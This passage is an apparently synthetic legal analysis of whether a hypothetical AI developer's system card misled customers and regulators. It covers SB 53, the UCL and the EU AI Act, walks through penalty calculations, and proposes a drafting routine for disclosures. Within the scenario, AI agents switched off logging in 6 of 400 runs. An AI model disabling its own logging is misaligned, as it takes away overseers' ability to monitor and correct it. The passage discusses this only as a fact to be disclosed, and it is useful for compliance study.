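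The UCL claim is also strong, as California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants suggests. The California Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2023), which gives the state's side, says the company's instructions for doctors listed minor risks but left out some of the most serious. The trial judge said the company had told only "the benign half" of the story.

Johnson & Johnson argued that doctors already knew about the risks. The appeal court rejected this argument, partly because doctors relied on the instructions and expected them to list the full range of complications. Tarnwick might similarly argue that specialists know outside tests are often short. But a hospital or bank that buys the model may rely on the card to learn how thorough the tests were.

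The court also refused to treat a limited review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as permission for the company's claims. Having told Cal OES about the three days would help Tarnwick even less, because Cal OES does not approve system cards.

The AI Office learned the truth, so Tarnwick faces no EU fine for misleading it. An investor could argue that Tarnwick relied on the outside test while hiding the test's main weakness, much as Arena did with its animal studies. The claim would probably fail unless the test's shortness mattered to the value of the shares, for example because the testers missed a fault that later forced Tarnwick to withdraw the model.

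The corrected version puts the limit before the result:

> Outside testers examined the model for three days and told us this was too short. They raised no serious concern in that time.

A note about the three days in an appendix would be much less effective, because many readers would see only the reassuring sentence.

### The withheld biological details

Tarnwick's redaction probably complies with all these laws. The company published the result and withheld only the materials and steps, which could help someone make a weapon. It also told readers that it had withheld something and why. It must keep the original text for five years, until at least March 2032.

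The deciding fact is that the withheld details agree with the published result. If the model had crossed the danger threshold in two of the 14 tests, the card would have been false, and the redaction would have hidden the proof. Even then, the AI Office would have had no ground for a fine under Article 101(1)(b) if the annex had included those two results.

The weak point is the word "details", because a reader cannot tell whether Tarnwick also withheld some bad results. A clearer version would be:

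> The model stayed below our danger threshold in all 14 biological tests. We have included all the results but withheld the materials and steps because they could help someone make a weapon.

### The risk rating that rose in April

Tarnwick's "low" rating was honest on 16 March but out of date by 20 April, so the outcome depends on why the rating changed and what the company did next.

If Tarnwick raised its estimate after running better tests on the same model, SB 53 does not require a new transparency report. It might require one if an April update gave the model new tools that made escape more likely, because the updated model could count as substantially modified. The section reproduced by the California Legislature requires Tarnwick's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified. If Tarnwick also promised in the framework to correct the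 card whenever a rating changes, leaving the card uncorrected is a separate violation because the company has not complied with its framework.

Suppose that on 3 May a sales manager emails the card to a bank and writes, "We rate the risk of losing control of this model as low." The email is a new statement, made 13 days after the company changed its rating. It would probably break the state bans even if the manager had not heard about the new rating, because a careful company would have told its sales staff.

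The UCL is a greater threat if Tarnwick leaves the card online. California could argue that the company was still using an outdated rating to sell the model, and the UCL has no good-faith exception. A clear date on the card would help Tarnwick, but customers generally expect the safety information on a product page to be current.

Courts are reluctant to make companies update statements that were true at the time, so an investor would have a better claim over a statement made after 20 April, such as an answer on an earnings call. The AI Office has no claim for misleading information because Tarnwick reported the change in May. It would have one if it had asked for the current rating in late April and Tarnwick had sent it the March card.

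Tarnwick should leave the original sentence in place and add a note directly below it:

> Updated 26 April 2027. We rated this risk as low on 16 March. After further tests, we now rate it as moderate.

If Tarnwick simply replaced "low" with "moderate", customers who had already read the card might never notice. The note does not need to explain how the model might escape.

### Two versions of the model

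The internal version completed 62% of the attack tasks and the released version completed 2%. Both figures are correct, and the safeguards explain the gap. As in New York's case against Exxon, two figures can differ because they measure different things.

The discrepancy should not lead to liability under any of these laws, as long as customers can use only the version with safeguards. If a business customer could switch the safeguards off in a settings menu, the 2% figure would be misleading, because the customer could use something much closer to the internal version.

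Tarnwick should also avoid writing that the model "can complete only 1 of 50 attack tasks". The internal result shows that the model has the ability to complete many more and that the safeguards usually stop it. Better wording would be:

> The version we released on 16 March 2027 completed 1 of 50 attack tasks with its safeguards on. A version without these safeguards, which only our staff can use, completed many more.

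The filing can include the exact figure of 31. In public, it would tell attackers how much they might gain by removing the safeguards.

The second sentence also helps because it is unsettled whether SB 53 requires a transparency report to cover internal-use assessments. If a court decided that it does, Tarnwick would at least have disclosed the main finding.

### The maximum penalties

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the maximum SB 53 penalty as $1 million "per violation" but does not define a violation. The total for Tarnwick's original card therefore depends on how a court counts violations. The calculations below leave out the sales manager's email and any broken promise in the framework.

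| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The whole card as one misleading statement | 1 | $1 million |
| The sentences on logging and outside testing separately | 2 | $2 million |
| Both sentences, plus an incomplete transparency report | 3 | $3 million |
| All of these, plus a missing incident report | 4 | $4 million |
| Both sentences, once for each of the 60 days from 16 March to 14 May | 120 | $120 million |

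Tarnwick would object to a third violation because it would pay twice for omitting the three days of testing. The fourth violation depends on whether the six runs met the definition of a critical safety incident.

The daily count is the least likely, since the section does not mention days. By contrast, the June 2026 discussion draft in Congress provided for penalties "per violation per day", which shows that legislators can easily specify a daily count when they want one.

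New York and Illinois could each impose up to $4 million for the two misleading sentences if they treated one as a first violation and the other as a later one. California's $2 million would bring the total for the three states to $10 million.

The EU maximum is far higher:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

But Tarnwick gave the AI Office the true account, so it does not face this fine for the misleading card. If the AI Office had asked in March about attempts to evade oversight and Tarnwick had replied with the card, the €600 million maximum would apply, because Tarnwick would have supplied incorrect information while its engineers had a record of the six runs.

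The maximum under the UCL is $2,500 per violation. Suppose Tarnwick left the card online for the 60 days and also emailed it to 40,000 business customers. A court could count the days or the emails:

60 days × $2,500 = $150,000

40,000 emails × $2,500 = $100 million

California courts have used both methods. According to the California Department of Justice, an appeal court upheld counting the days on which the retailer Overstock's misrepresentations appeared online. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the courts counted each misleading communication. Tarnwick could not subtract the emails that nobody opened, because California courts have rejected similar arguments about junk mail.

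The emails would be fairly easy to compare with Johnson & Johnson's marketing, which the appeal court described as highly targeted. The public web page is more like the newspaper advertisement in *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979). The newspapers had a circulation of more than a million, so counting every copy would have allowed penalties of over $2.5 billion. The court considered that excessive for the conduct and required another method.

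California can also seek penalties under its False Advertising Law. According to the appeal opinion in the Johnson & Johnson case, by McConnell (2022), the trial judge found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and imposed $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million in all. If a court penalised Tarnwick's 40,000 emails under both laws, the maximum would double to $200 million.

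The appeal court then removed about $42 million, which covered roughly 33,500 conversations with doctors, because the state had not proved that every one included a misleading statement. California would face the same difficulty with Tarnwick's sales calls unless it had recordings or a script that the sales staff reliably followed.

### Why the maximum does not predict the penalty

A judge who counts a very large number of violations can set a small penalty for each. *People v. Ashford University* (2024) concerned misleading sales calls by a private university. Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* reports that the trial judge imposed a $22 million penalty, at $9 per call. At $2,500 per call, the penalty would have been more than $6 billion. The appeal court found that the judge had wrongly counted some of the calls.

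For Tarnwick's 40,000 emails, the penalty under the UCL alone would be $360,000 at the Ashford rate and $50 million at the Johnson & Johnson rate. Because these figures differ so widely, the $100 million maximum is a poor guide to the likely penalty.

Neither earlier case closely matches Tarnwick's. The trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson had wilfully concealed serious risks for nearly twenty years, but imposed only half the maximum penalty for each violation. Ashford's misconduct lasted more than a decade. Tarnwick misled business customers for two months and told the authorities the truth, which should count in its favour. The ticket of 26 February would count heavily against it, especially if the executives who approved the card had read it.

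SB 53 and the EU AI Act also tie the size of the penalty to the seriousness of the conduct, and even Facebook's fine under EU merger law was only about half the maximum.

A low maximum penalty can also give a company false comfort. Tarnwick might pay only $2 million under SB 53 but still lose several large customers, or spend years under a court order that controls how it tests its models.

### A drafting routine for developers

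Tarnwick needs a routine that starts before anyone drafts either document. Its basis should be a single register of claims, from which one team writes the filing and another writes the card. An entry for the six runs might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agents switched off logging in 6 of 400 runs |
| Evidence | Network records and the engineers' ticket |
| Model and use | Internal version, ordinary company work |
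| Dates | Runs before 1 March 2027; discovery on 26 February |
| Uncertainty | Other runs may be missing from the count |
| Wording for the filing | Full account, including the method |
| Wording for the card | Number of runs, without the method |
| Reason for the difference | The method could help someone disable logging |

Neither team should make a safety claim that has no entry. The register should also include complaints about the tests, such as the testers' email about having only three days. If the company leaves a finding out of the card, it should record the reason at the time, since a reason invented a year later will be much less convincing.

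With a careful register, Tarnwick could show that it tried to make its statements accurate, and could more easily prove that an honest mistake was also reasonable. Its lawyers may worry that the register will become evidence against the company, and an Attorney General could demand it. But the ticket and the network records would reveal the six runs even if there were no register.

Tarnwick should also record who received each version of the card. Johnson & Johnson complained that the state's expert had extrapolated from one salesperson's history, but the appeal court accepted the expert's figures, partly because the company had failed to supply data that would have allowed a more precise count.

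One reviewer who belongs to neither drafting team should read both documents in full, with access to everything the company plans to redact and the authority to delay publication. Because the card came out two months before the filing, the review has two stages. The reviewer compares the card with the register and the previous filing in March, then compares the new filing with the card in May. The company corrects any misleading sentence before it sends the filing.

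The reviewer should also check the card against the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reports that in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pointed to its system card as a detailed account of the model's "full testing and governance process". A company that may need to rely on its card like this should confirm before release that the card describes the process its framework requires.

Each result in the card needs a short scope note beside it, such as "Released version, safeguards on, tested 1–12 March 2027." A general statement at the front that "results may vary between versions" is too easy to miss and too vague. If a claim covers every version, the reviewer should ask for evidence about each one.

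The company should mark and explain each redaction at the point where it removed the text, and the reviewer should check that the remaining text is not misleading.

The routine also needs events that automatically reopen the card:

- the company changes a risk rating;
- a new finding contradicts a published sentence;
- staff discover that a test was faulty;
- the company changes the model or its safeguards enough to affect a published result.

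Tarnwick could give itself four business days to publish a correction, the same period that listed companies have to report certain events to investors. It would then have updated its loss-of-control rating by 26 April, a week before the sales manager wrote to the bank. Tarnwick should put this deadline in its framework only if it can reliably meet it, because breaking its own framework would violate SB 53. It should also send the correction to the 40,000 customers who received the card by email, since few of them will check the web page again.
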